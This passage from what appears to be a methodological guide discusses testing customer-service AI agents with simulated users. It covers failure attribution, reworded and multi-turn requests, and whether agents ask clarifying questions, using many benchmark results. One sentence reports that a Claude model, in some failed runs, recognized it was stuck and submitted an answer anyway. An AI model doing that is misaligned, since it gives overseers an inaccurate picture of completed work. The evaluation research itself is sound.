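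The agent's share differs by about 24 percentage points, with a 95% margin of roughly ±19, so agents were probably at fault less often with people, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The 40% for simulated users is consistent with the tau²-bench audit, where critical errors could account for nearly half of GPT-4.1's failures in the shop.

A failure that the researchers blamed on a person isn't necessarily a flaw in the test. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the higher figure to ambiguity, misunderstanding and people who followed only part of the brief. Ignoring part of the brief is a role-playing mistake, but real customers are often ambiguous. If the agent could have cleared up the ambiguity with a question, it is responsible for the wording failure under the rule given earlier. Seshadri and colleagues warn that tests with simulated users may overemphasize execution errors and hide these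 other difficulties. A shop that used only a simulated user might focus on checking item numbers when it should be teaching the agent to ask clarifying questions.

The kinds of error also differed. Agents left out or misstated information the customer had asked for in 31.4% of conversations with simulated users, compared with 12.2–23.6% across the groups of human users. They took unnecessary actions less often with simulated users, in 5.6% of conversations compared with 7.6–13.3%. The rate of wrong arguments with simulated users was 32.2%, within the human range of 23.2–45.8%. These counts describe the errors in the calls but don't identify their causes. A wrong item number can come from the agent's mistake or from a customer who described the wrong item.

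### Gaps in success between groups of people

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the American participants. With the simulated user, it succeeded 50% of the time on the same 18 tasks, because of how the researchers chose them. The overall difference is small because larger differences between groups of tasks partly cancel out. On tasks the agent had failed all five times with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

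Some of the first gap comes from how the tasks were selected. A task chosen because it failed five times in a row would probably succeed a little more often on a rerun, even with the same simulated user. Selection can't explain the second gap. The average shop task succeeded 67.8% of the time with GPT-4o as the user, so the middling tasks should have succeeded more often on reruns, if anything.

Seshadri and colleagues also compared speakers of two American dialects. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White participants who mainly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after they allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew with age, from 8 percentage points among people under 35 to 19 among those 55 and over, but the older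 group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, compared with about 40 in the other groups. The researchers recruited by race and dialect together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. They also didn't hold the content of the messages fixed, so the study doesn't establish that dialect itself caused the failures.

The simulated user matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less closely than speakers of Standard American English. Averaged over the six levels of difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real people by 20.3 points for the first group and 11.7 points for the second. Among participants aged 18–34 in the other countries, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. The differences between these countries were not statistically significant.

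The study tested only one agent, GPT-4o, in one domain and in English. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current agents. A stronger agent makes fewer errors of its own, which would raise the share of failures caused by users, but it may also recover from more of the users' mistakes, which would lower that share.

In a later analysis, Kantharuban and Mueller attributed only 21% of failures to the user, compared with 62.2% in the earlier study. They used conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected between people and a GPT-5.2 agent. Unlike the earlier study, theirs included airline tasks, used a language model to assign most of the labels after a researcher had corrected its early batches, and put failures of the test environment in a separate category. Zhou and colleagues had also already dropped participants who played the user badly, which removed many user errors from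 the count. Neither figure is a general estimate of how often customers cause failures.

### Making the simulated user more lifelike

Prompting the simulated user to behave more like a person has had mixed results so far. When Seshadri and colleagues told theirs to use fewer polite phrases, its results moved closer to those of several groups it had matched badly, including the Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from those of Standard American English speakers. Giving it a typical name and home city moved its results closer to those of participants in India but further from those of participants in Kenya.

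Zhou and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The simulated user became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its success rates moved further from the human ones.

A simulated user can seem human without producing the results that people do. Kantharuban and Mueller tested a method that generates detailed personas for the simulated user. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, it scored highest on an automatic measure of human-like behaviour, though it had an advantage because its developers had optimized it for the same features. Yet the agent succeeded in only 27% of those conversations, compared with 61% of conversations with people, and the simulated user caused 88% of the failures. A tester should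 therefore compare success rates and causes of failure with those of people, and treat style as secondary.

### Adjusted success and its bias

If a simulated user caused some of the failures, the tempting correction is to leave those runs out. Kantharuban and Mueller calculate this as adjusted success:

adjusted success = successes ÷ (successes + failures caused by the agent)

Excluding failures caused by the user or the test environment raises the success rate from 61% to 75% in the conversations with people, and from 22% to 70% in those with UserLM, a model trained specifically to write like a user.

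The 70% is close to the human 75%, but it excludes roughly 69 of every 100 runs. The agent's success rate across all runs could be anywhere from 22%, if every excluded run counted as a failure, to about 91%, if every one counted as a success.

Kantharuban and Mueller caution that the measure compares different samples, because a different set of runs is removed for each simulated user. With tau²-bench's ordinary simulated user, the same agent's adjusted success was 53% when Llama 3.1 8B played the customer, 81% with GPT-5.4 Mini and 84% with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. These figures would be about the same if the adjustment isolated the agent's ability.

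The method is biased partly because it checks only failed runs for user mistakes. Suppose the simulated user makes a mistake in 20 of 100 runs, and the agent recovers in ten of them and fails in the other ten. The agent passes 60 of the remaining 80. Removing only the ten failures caused by user mistakes gives an adjusted success rate of 70 out of 90, or 78%. When the simulated user makes no mistakes, the agent's success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. To get that figure, the tester has to check passing runs for user mistakes too and remove all 20 affected runs.

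Removing the runs in which the simulated user made a mistake may leave an easier set of runs, because difficult tasks need longer conversations, which give the simulated user more chances to go wrong. Replacing each removed run with a new run of the same task at least keeps every task's weight the same.

The label "environment" can hide agent errors because it includes conversations that reached the turn limit. An agent can cause this by wasting turns, and removing the run would then excuse the agent. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulated user, raw success was 40% and users caused only 9% of failures, so most of the runs that the adjustment removed must have been environment failures.

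Discarding broken runs can greatly inflate an agent's score, as a scoring rule in tau-bench shows. Yano and colleagues found that the benchmark treats an empty reply or a malformed call as an infrastructure fault, retries it up to three times, and leaves the run out of the average if the fault persists. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies. It scored 93.3% under the original rule and 28.7% when they counted its broken runs as failures. Their corrected rule counts a run as a failure if the agent produced the broken output, and discards it only if the simulated user did.

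Adjusted success is still useful, but the tester should always report it with the raw figure, the number of runs removed and the reasons for removing them. When the users are real people, some will always be confusing, and removing every failure in which a customer was confusing shows only how the agent would do if customers never were.

### A procedure for checking the simulated user

The check starts with an audit, before the tester calculates any shares. Two people compare a random sample of conversations with the customer's brief, marking every departure from it and whether it helped or hindered the agent. The sample should include equal numbers of passing and failing runs from all four conditions, because a simulated user may behave differently after a vague opening than after a clear one. If 60 randomly chosen conversations contain no critical error, the tester can be about 95% confident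 that the true rate is below 5%. If there are errors, the tester can use their rate in each condition to judge whether they could distort the gains as well as the execution share. Because the sample has equal numbers of passes and failures, the tester must weight the two groups by how often they occur before estimating the overall error rate.

The tester should set the limit on critical errors before seeing the audit, based on how often the agent fails. A reasonable limit is that critical errors account for at most one in ten failures. If the agent fails 20% of its runs, critical errors can occur in no more than 2% of conversations, and confirming this takes about 150 conversations without one. The simulated users in the tau²-bench shop and airline would have exceeded this limit whatever the agent's failure rate. If critical errors are too frequent, the tester can clarify the briefs, add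 conditional rules like those in τ-Knowledge, or change the simulated user's model, and then has to audit a new sample.

Next, the tester repeats the four conditions with a simulated user from a different developer. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, changing only the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised GPT-4o's success on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. Here, a change in the gains matters more than a change in overall success. If a clear request adds 0.4 with one simulated user and 0.1 with the other, the effect of wording depends on the choice of simulated user, and the tester should report both numbers. Even if the two models agree, they may share habits, such as volunteering too much information, so the tester still needs a comparison with people.

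That comparison can be small. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a subset of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones, then reporting whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions hold. To compare the causes of failure, the people should work through the same four conditions as the simulated user, with the same opening messages, and the same annotators should label both sets of failures. The participants should vary in age and dialect. Conversations in which a participant ignored the brief should be counted and reported separately. The number of failures matters more than the number of conversations. With 45 failures in each group, the margin of error on a difference in shares was about ±19 percentage points, and halving it would take about 180 in each.

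## Rewording the user's request without changing the task

The four-condition design compares a clear request with a vague one. A request that includes all the facts can also cause failures if the customer buries them in a long story, sends them one message at a time, or writes angrily. To measure these effects, the tester writes several versions of the same request and runs the agent on each, keeping everything else fixed.

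### Five versions of the jacket request

All five versions below give the order number, the item, the colour and the size. The tester pairs them with the distinct descriptions of `return_item` and `exchange_item` so that similar instructions can't cause failures.

| Version | What the customer writes | What differs from the clear version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "I'd like to swap the black jacket in order 4471 for the same one in blue, size medium." | Nothing |
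| Paraphrased | "Could you exchange my black jacket for a blue medium? Same style, order 4471." | Choice and order of words |
| Wordy | "My cousin is getting married in June and I've only just heard that the whole family is wearing blue. The jacket in order 4471 fits perfectly, but it's black, so I'd like to swap it for the same one in blue, medium again." | Irrelevant detail |
| Emotional | "I've been on this site for twenty minutes and I'm fed up. Swap the black jacket in order 4471 for the same one in blue, size medium. How hard can it be?" | Tone |
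| Spread over turns | "I'd like to swap a jacket", then "it's the black one in order 4471", then "I want the same one in blue", then "size medium" | Number of messages |

Each version should change only one thing. If the angry customer also rambled, the tester couldn't tell whether the anger or the rambling had confused the agent. In the spread-out version, the simulated user sends the next fact whether or not the agent asks for it, so the agent always has all the facts by the fourth message. Requests that never supply a needed fact, or supply it only when the agent asks, test something else.

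The differences between versions may be small, so the tester needs many runs. If the agent passes around 90% of runs, running 50 tasks ten times in each version gives a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points on the difference between two versions.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Rewording can change the task by accident. If the angry customer wrote "I'm fed up with this jacket", a sensible agent might offer a refund and fail the task, and we would learn nothing from that failure about how it handles anger.

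Repeating the independent check of the base tasks for each version of the request guards against changing the task. A version passes if every reader, working from that version alone, reaches the end state in the answer key. Nobody should read two versions of the same task, because someone who has seen the clear one will fill gaps in the others from memory. With two readers per version, ten people can cover all the tasks if each person reads one version of every task and switches versions from task to task.

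Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, partly automated the check that rewording leaves the task unchanged. A language model split each instruction into short pieces and reworded them. The researchers then ran the original instruction, the pieces joined in one message, and the pieces joined in a shuffled order, ten times each. They kept an instruction only if both joined versions scored at least 80% as high as the original, and two of the researchers reviewed every instruction kept. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same 80% threshold to questions that a model answers with the help of retrieved documents.

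This filter is easy to run, but it selects instructions by how well a model does on them. It can throw out a rewording that kept the meaning but confused the model, which is the effect a wording test is meant to measure. The remaining instructions therefore make rewording look safer than it is. Ten runs are also too few for a strict check. If the original passes nine times, the joined version needs eight passes, and a rewording that cuts the true success rate from 90% to 70% would still meet that threshold 38% of the time. Human readers avoid the selection problem because their verdict doesn't depend on any agent's score.

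### Wordy, impatient and emotional customers

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how agents cope with difficult users, but they differ in how closely they keep to the original task.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, used a language model to add noise to the user's side of tasks from tau²-bench and VitaBench, another benchmark with simulated users. They repeatedly revised the model's prompt to lower the score of a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the same final prompt for every agent, so that no agent faced noise tailored to its own weaknesses.

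In Wang and colleagues' results, the average success rate across 25 model configurations fell from 64% to 56% on tau²-bench and from 41% to 33% on VitaBench. Faulty results from the operations had a much larger effect, lowering the tau²-bench average to 42%. The researchers suggest that a language model can often repair a badly worded request from its general knowledge but cannot work out the real state of a database from a faulty result.

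These drops probably overstate the effect of harmless rewording. The noise includes contradictory and ambiguous instructions and changes of topic as well as irrelevant detail, and contradictions hurt the agents most. An agent can solve a contradictory request by asking which instruction to follow, but the request can still fail the readers' check because two people interpret it differently. The researchers also searched for the most harmful noise, which ordinary customers don't do.

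RUT-Bench comes closer to pure rewording. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 234 tasks with a cooperative user, then rewrote the user's messages in six ways. The impatient version changes only the tone, adding blame and pressure. The "information overload" version adds background and side remarks. A language model checked that each version kept the same goal and that the agent could still work out the arguments.

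| Models | Cooperative user | Impatient user | Information overload | Needed facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five proprietary models | 42.9% | 38.1% | 35.9% | 23.5% |
| Seven open-weight models | 36.4% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Seven small or efficient models | 16.4% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 7.3% |

A gap of five or seven points on 234 tasks could easily be chance for a single model. It is more persuasive that 18 of the 19 models did worse with both the impatient and the long-winded user. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, passed only about 1% of the tasks in any version.

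Even so, these customers' behavior explains few of the failures. The proprietary models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, failed 57% of tasks with the cooperative user and 62% with the impatient one. Impatience therefore explains roughly one in 13 failures with impatient users, and irrelevant detail explains about one in nine failures with long-winded users. Most of the other failures came from problems that any customer would have run into. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures of four of the models, and the most common type was making calls in the wrong order, often by changing a record before looking it up.

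*τ-Emotion-Bench* covers a wider range of emotions, but its main results can't isolate their effect on the failure rate because they include no calm version of the same tasks. It combines 22 emotions, such as annoyance, anxiety and relief, with levels of politeness, urgency and trust, and gives the combination to the simulated user as a written instruction. Each task uses only the emotion that suits its story. A dissatisfied customer can also end the conversation, which counts as a failure. The original task had no such limit on the customer's patience, so an agent may fail only because it needed to ask one more question.

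The results vary greatly with the model that plays the customer. On the same tasks with the same emotions, the agent GLM-5.3 passed 78.6% of its runs when GLM-5.2 played the customer and 51.9% when Qwen3-235B did. It passed all three runs of a task 66.5% of the time with GLM-5.2 and 31.7% with Qwen3-235B. Outright mistakes by the simulated customer don't seem to explain the low scores, since a check confirmed them in only 1.1% of failed runs. The two models may act out the same emotion differently, with one perhaps giving up sooner. A tester who wants to measure the effect of anger should write the angry message by hand, as in the jacket table, and compare it with a calm message containing the same facts.

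### The same facts over several turns

Spreading a request over several messages has a much larger effect than changing its tone. Laban and colleagues split up instructions from six kinds of existing tasks, including tool-calling tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. One of these instructions asks for a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. The split version begins with "Let's make a 35-min playlist" and gives the artists and the minutes for each in separate messages.

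They ran each instruction in three ways:

- The agent gets the full request in one message, in its original wording.
- The agent gets the reworded pieces as a list in one message.
- The agent gets the reworded pieces over several turns, at most one per turn. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and picks the piece that best fits the agent's last reply. The agent has no warning that more is coming.

The agent gets everything at once in both the full request and the joined pieces, so comparing them isolates the effect of the new wording. Comparing the joined pieces with the spread-out ones isolates the effect of spreading them out, because the wording is nearly the same (the simulated user rephrases a little). Comparing only the full and spread-out requests would mix the two effects.

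On the tool-calling tasks, rewording made almost no difference and spreading the pieces out made a very large one.

| Model | Full request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 90.0% | 89.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |

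Across all six kinds of task, models scored 95% as high with the joined pieces as with the full request, but only 61% as high with the spread-out pieces. The 80% filter may inflate the 95% figure, but it can't explain the gap between the two. Rewording alone hurt three of the weakest models more, and they scored 86–92% as high with the joined pieces, so wording deserves more attention when the agent runs on a small model.

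Performance depended less on the number of turns than on whether there was more than one. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split the same 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and most of the drop in performance appeared with two. These instructions were unusually complex, though, and simpler ones might hold up better.

All 15 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the size of the drop may not apply to current agents, but the effect has persisted. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) repeats the comparison with five models. All five did worse when the request arrived in pieces, and the losses were relatively large on the tool-calling and database tasks.

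It is also unclear how large the drop would be for an agent that changes real records. The models in the 2025 experiment could try again after each new piece of the request, and the score counted their best attempt. An agent in the tau²-bench shop can't retry an exchange, so making one too early would fail the task, although the shop's confirmation step should prevent many such mistakes.

### Best-case ability and unreliability

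An agent can score lower because it can no longer do a task at all or because it now succeeds only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each condition and calculated two numbers from the scores, which range from 0 to 100:

best-case ability = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Spreading out the full request lowered average best-case ability across all instructions by 16% and raised average unreliability by 112%. For a typical instruction, good and bad runs of the spread-out version scored about 50 points apart.

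These measures are coarse for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Suppose the jacket agent passes all ten runs with the full request and six of ten with the spread-out one. Its best-case ability is 100 both times, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Any number of passes from two to eight would give the same two scores for the spread-out request. The split therefore shows that the models could still complete most of the spread-out tasks, but not how often they succeeded. A tester should also report the plain success rate.

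Setting the temperature of both the agent and the simulated user to zero doesn't make spread-out conversations reliable. Unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 3 to 7 when GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini received the full request at once. The spread-out version of a task therefore needs more reruns than the others.

### Is the drop only poor memory?

When the reworded pieces were joined into one message, the agents did almost as well as they did with the original wording, so the new wording doesn't explain the drop in performance. The agents may instead be forgetting what the customer wrote three messages earlier.

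Testing whether forgetting explains the drop takes a further comparison. Laban and colleagues ran spread-out conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and added a last message that restated every piece. If forgetting were the whole problem, this message should have brought the score back to the level scored with the joined pieces.

| Condition (average of four kinds of task) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
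|---|---|---|
| Pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| Pieces over several turns, all restated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Pieces over several turns, earlier ones repeated each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |

The restatement recovered 55% of the loss for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of that recovery may not come from reminding the model of forgotten facts, because the last message also told it that its earlier answers were wrong and gave it another try. So forgetting can explain at most about half of the drop. The rest remained even though the last message contained every fact. A model that saw the same list in a fresh conversation, without the earlier messages and its own replies to them, did better.

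The most likely cause is an early guess that the model never fully abandons. In the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first offered an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. These figures come from recorded runs, so they don't prove that answering early caused the failures. A direct test would keep the user's messages and replace the model's earlier replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* examines the replies themselves as a possible cause.

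More recent evidence also suggests that agents fail for reasons other than poor memory. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 490 conversations about everyday matters such as travel, money and careers, in which the agents give advice but don't operate software. Each model passed 87–96% of the conversations that mainly required keeping track of changing facts. But the models averaged only about 25% on those in which the right answer was to stop and object, for instance when a small project had grown far beyond the user's means.

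Chen and colleagues then took cases that a model had consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final question into one prompt. As a control, they did the same with cases that a model had consistently passed.

| What the conversation tests | Failures that became passes in one prompt | Passes that remained passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of changing facts | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Combining limits from different turns | 78.1% | 92.0% |
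| Putting a firm requirement above a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Objecting when a plan outgrows the user's means | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Returning to a decision that was never settled | 1.6% | 13.6% |

Overall, half of the 320 failures became passes, so in those cases the conversation itself had made the task harder. The control supports this conclusion for the first two rows, where nearly all the runs that had passed still passed after the change. In the last row only three of 22 did, so the single prompt was evidently a harder or different task, and the 1.6% is weak evidence about the effect of turns. The readers' check catches the same problem in a reworded request.

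They also tried three repairs with four models on 200 of the conversations: having the model keep track of the user's situation, write a running summary, or check its answer before sending it. The average success rate was 37.2% without a repair and between 36.8% and 37.7% with one. The summary raised one OpenAI model's success rate from 43.6% to 50.9% but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 41.3% to 38.1%. A running summary should have helped nearly all the models if they had mainly been forgetting facts. In one conversation, the summary did harm by recording a plan to sell something as already settled, and the model then worked out the details of the sale without asking whether it was necessary.

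A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't help much either. Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask questions. Its average score on requests spread over several turns rose by one point, while its score on the tool-calling tasks fell from 65% to 59%.

### Recording failures in the spread-out version

When the agent succeeds with the joined pieces but fails when the same pieces arrive over several turns, the tester can use the timing of the first wrong call that changes the database to decide which cause to record. If the jacket agent calls `exchange_item` with 1125 before the customer has mentioned a size, it has guessed, and the cause is missing information. If it makes that call after the customer has written "size medium", the request was complete and clear, and the cause is an execution error as long as the agent knew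 which operation to use.

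## Leaving out information and checking whether the agent asks

Every version of the jacket request so far contained all the facts by its last message. Customers also leave facts out, and an agent may then guess instead of asking. A tester can measure how often this happens by removing one fact from a task the agent normally completes and recording what the agent does.

### Removing one fact

The colour is a better fact to remove from the jacket request than the size. The customer is returning a medium, so an agent that ships another medium without asking has made a sensible assumption. Suppose the shop also stocks the jacket in green (item 1126, medium), and the customer writes, "I'd like to swap the black jacket in order 4471 for the same one in another colour, size medium." The customer's brief specifies blue, but nothing in the database or the policy favours blue over green.

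The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove one fact from a sound base task and change nothing else.
2. Confirm that at least two end states now fit the request, the policy and the database. Two people who haven't seen the full request list every result they would accept.
3. Put the missing fact in the simulated user's brief, to release only when the agent asks about it.
4. Run the task many times in three conditions: with the fact in the request, with the fact available if the agent asks, and with a user who refuses to give it.
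5. Record whether the agent asked before changing anything, whether the question was about the missing fact, and whether the agent's later calls used the reply.

The second step matters because removing a fact can leave a request that is different but complete. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the ages, it becomes a valid request for all users, which an agent has no reason to question.

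Pu and colleagues removed pieces of instructions from three existing benchmarks and ran agents several times on each shortened task. They called a gap critical if every run failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if every run succeeded. This test can show that a gap affects results, but the label depends on the agents used. For example, if an instruction left out a colour and the agents all correctly guessed blue, the gap would count as benign, even though a person listing the end states that fit the instruction would notice that green fits too.

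How the tester removes the fact also matters. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident wrong assumptions when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "an appropriate color", while deleting the detail altogether could make the gap easier to notice. The tester should therefore use the same method throughout.

### What agents lose when they have to ask

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) used the same three conditions. It has 516 hand-adapted tasks on nine simulated apps, including ones for shopping, email and music. Some tasks leave out a necessary fact, some ask for something impossible, some need the user's approval, and 210 combine these features. In one task, the user wants to email a friend a workout note but has two, one with a plan and one about motivation.

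The simulated user in AppWorld-UL is given only a short list of questions and their answers. Before replying, the language model playing the user has to identify which listed question, if any, the agent has asked. If none matches, it tells the agent to find out or decide for itself. When the researchers read 312 of its replies, they found only four mistakes. GPT-5.5's overall score stayed between 39% and 45% when different models played the user.

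| GPT-5.5 on AppWorld-UL | Answer supplied at the start | Answer available if asked | Answer refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a missing fact | 83.3% | 38.2% | 24.5% |
| All tasks | 78.1% | 41.8% | 12.8% |

On tasks with a missing fact, success fell by 45 percentage points when the agent had to ask. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because when the user could supply the answer, a run passed only if the agent had also asked every necessary question. A lucky guess therefore counted as a failure. Guessing clearly works on some of these tasks, since GPT-5.5 still passed about a quarter of them when the user refused to answer. In the jacket task, which has two equally likely colours, an agent that never asks would guess correctly in half its runs.

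*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to ask a person for help, using tasks they can rarely pass by guessing. Its 300 programming and database tasks contain 1,131 gaps, three to five in each. About 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. The answer to each gap must be hard to guess, such as an exact timeout in milliseconds, and not a common engineering default. The researchers kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to 90% when given every answer.

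| Passed at least one of three runs | Database tasks, all answers supplied | Database tasks, agent had to ask | Programming tasks, all answers supplied | Programming tasks, agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

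A later model, GPT-5.5, passed 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

An agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass, so these drops exaggerate how often it misses any one gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions that addressed 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would resolve all four in only 14% of runs. Leaving only one gap in each task makes it easier to tell why an agent failed.

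An agent can spot many of the gaps only after it starts work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written database task but no access to the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps. The jacket agent may not realize it needs to ask about the colour until it looks up the stock. The tester should therefore accept a question at any point before the first change to the database.

Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23.0% of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%, although users left out requirements most often on these tasks.

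### The ask-or-guess decision table

The three records from each run are enough to sort most failures. The tester starts at the top of the table and stops at the first row that fits.

| What the agent did | Jacket example | Cause to record | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked nothing before the change and guessed wrong | Ships green | Wording; agent responsible, did not ask | Teach the agent to notice the gap |
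| Asked, but not about the missing fact | Asks "Anything else I should know?", then ships green | Wording; agent responsible, poor question | Teach it to ask specific questions |
| Asked the right question but didn't use the answer | The customer answers "blue", and the agent ships green | Execution, ignored answer | Check the call against the conversation |
| Used the answer correctly but made another mistake | Ships blue in large | Execution, later error | Check the other arguments |

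If the agent makes a wrong call after the customer has supplied the missing fact, and the two operations have distinct descriptions, that counts as an execution failure, as it does when a request is spread over several turns. Before recording that the agent asked a poor question, a person should also read the reply, since the simulated user may have failed to recognize a good question. In a validation test, the language model that answers questions in HiL-Bench recognized 91% of valid questions.

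Chen and colleagues list five kinds of agent error in AppWorld-UL, and all five fit the table:

- An agent that misses the problem, or notices it but invents an answer, has asked nothing.
- An agent that describes the problem too vaguely for the user to help has asked a poor question.
- An agent that asks several questions at once and mixes up the replies has failed to use an answer.
- An agent that gets the answer but forgets an earlier requirement has made a later error.

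They don't report how often each kind occurred.

Trinh and colleagues counted errors by having a language model label more than 3,600 failed runs. Each category combines the ability that failed (using tools, reasoning or keeping to the goal) with the kind of error. In the database tasks, most of the GPT models' tool-use failures were calls to the right tool with the wrong arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 more often kept exploring and never made the decisive call.

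In nine of the 20 Claude runs (45%) that failed by losing sight of the goal, the model recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, though 20 runs is a small sample. We also can't use the labels to fill in the decision table, because a wrong argument could come from a question the agent never asked or from an answer it ignored.

Evaluators need to count lucky guesses separately among passing runs. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use websites for someone wearing smart glasses, whose requests can fit several objects in view. In 99 runs with this kind of ambiguity, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 71 but obtained the clarifying answer in only 38. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 48 and obtained it in 15. Each model therefore passed at least 33 runs without the answer. Later footage may have helped in some of them, but a grader that checks only the website's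 final state can't distinguish a guess from a good inference.

### Control tasks with nothing missing

An agent that asks about everything would score very well on tasks with missing information. To catch this, the tester pairs each of these tasks with a control task in which the request includes that information. If the customer has already written "blue, size medium" and the agent asks which colour, the question is unnecessary.

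An agent's question on a control task can be justified. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no information value if the answer can't change the agent's beliefs, its permission to act or the value of its options. By that rule, "Shall I go ahead with the blue medium?" is useful if the shop's policy requires confirmation, because a yes gives the agent permission to act.

Another kind of control leaves a fact out of the request but puts it where the agent can find it. In *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks to call "Alex from work". The contact list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so the agent needn't ask. It would be a similar case if a customer forgot the order number for a black jacket but had only one order containing one. *iPrefBench* (2026),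 a test of phone-using agents, also separates facts in the user's history from those only the user knows. The best agent asked about just 44.3% of the facts only the user knew.

Even agents that ask too few questions often ask needless ones. In *PersonaCUABench*, the models asked 609 questions in total, of which 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, 23% were about no requirement at all, and only 24% were about one the user had left out. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its runs on one benchmark. Across the benchmarks, a language model judged that GPT-5.2 over-asked in 38% of the runs in which it asked questions.

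Researchers disagree about whether to penalize extra questions in the main score. Trinh and colleagues do, by combining precision (the share of questions that concern a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps the agent asked about):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that needs 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives an F1 score of 14.5%. Chen and colleagues score only recall in AppWorld-UL, because a question missing from their list can still be reasonable. Control tasks, which leave nothing out, mostly avoid the need to judge whether an unlisted question is reasonable. The tester reports how often the agent asked the right question when a fact was missing and how often it asked a needless question when nothing was missing. Reporting both rates reveals an agent that always asks, because it scores 100%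 on each.

### When asking helps and when it hurts

Requests can be faulty in ways other than missing a fact. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced four kinds of fault into tasks that models could already solve, then ran seven models with and without permission to ask questions. The table shows the average gain from asking on operating system and database tasks, with jacket examples added for illustration.

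| Fault | Jacket example | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter: a value is missing, vague or wrong | "Swap it for another colour" | 19.8 points |
| Expression: the wording is ambiguous | "Swap it for the other one" | 14.8 points |
| Intention: the goal is unclear | "This jacket isn't working for me" | 8.9 points |
| Premise: the request assumes something false | "Swap it for the blue one in small", which the shop doesn't stock | 8.4 points |

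Two of the paper's tables give different scores for GPT-5.2 without questions, but leaving that model out changes these averages by no more than 1.3 points.

Asking helps most when one specific answer fills the gap. A false premise is harder to resolve because the agent first has to discover that the request can't work. Some of the faults change a value instead of removing it. If a customer's message says "green" when the hidden goal is blue, the agent has no reason to ask, so the tester can't use its failure to judge whether it is willing to ask. A missing-information test should therefore only remove facts.

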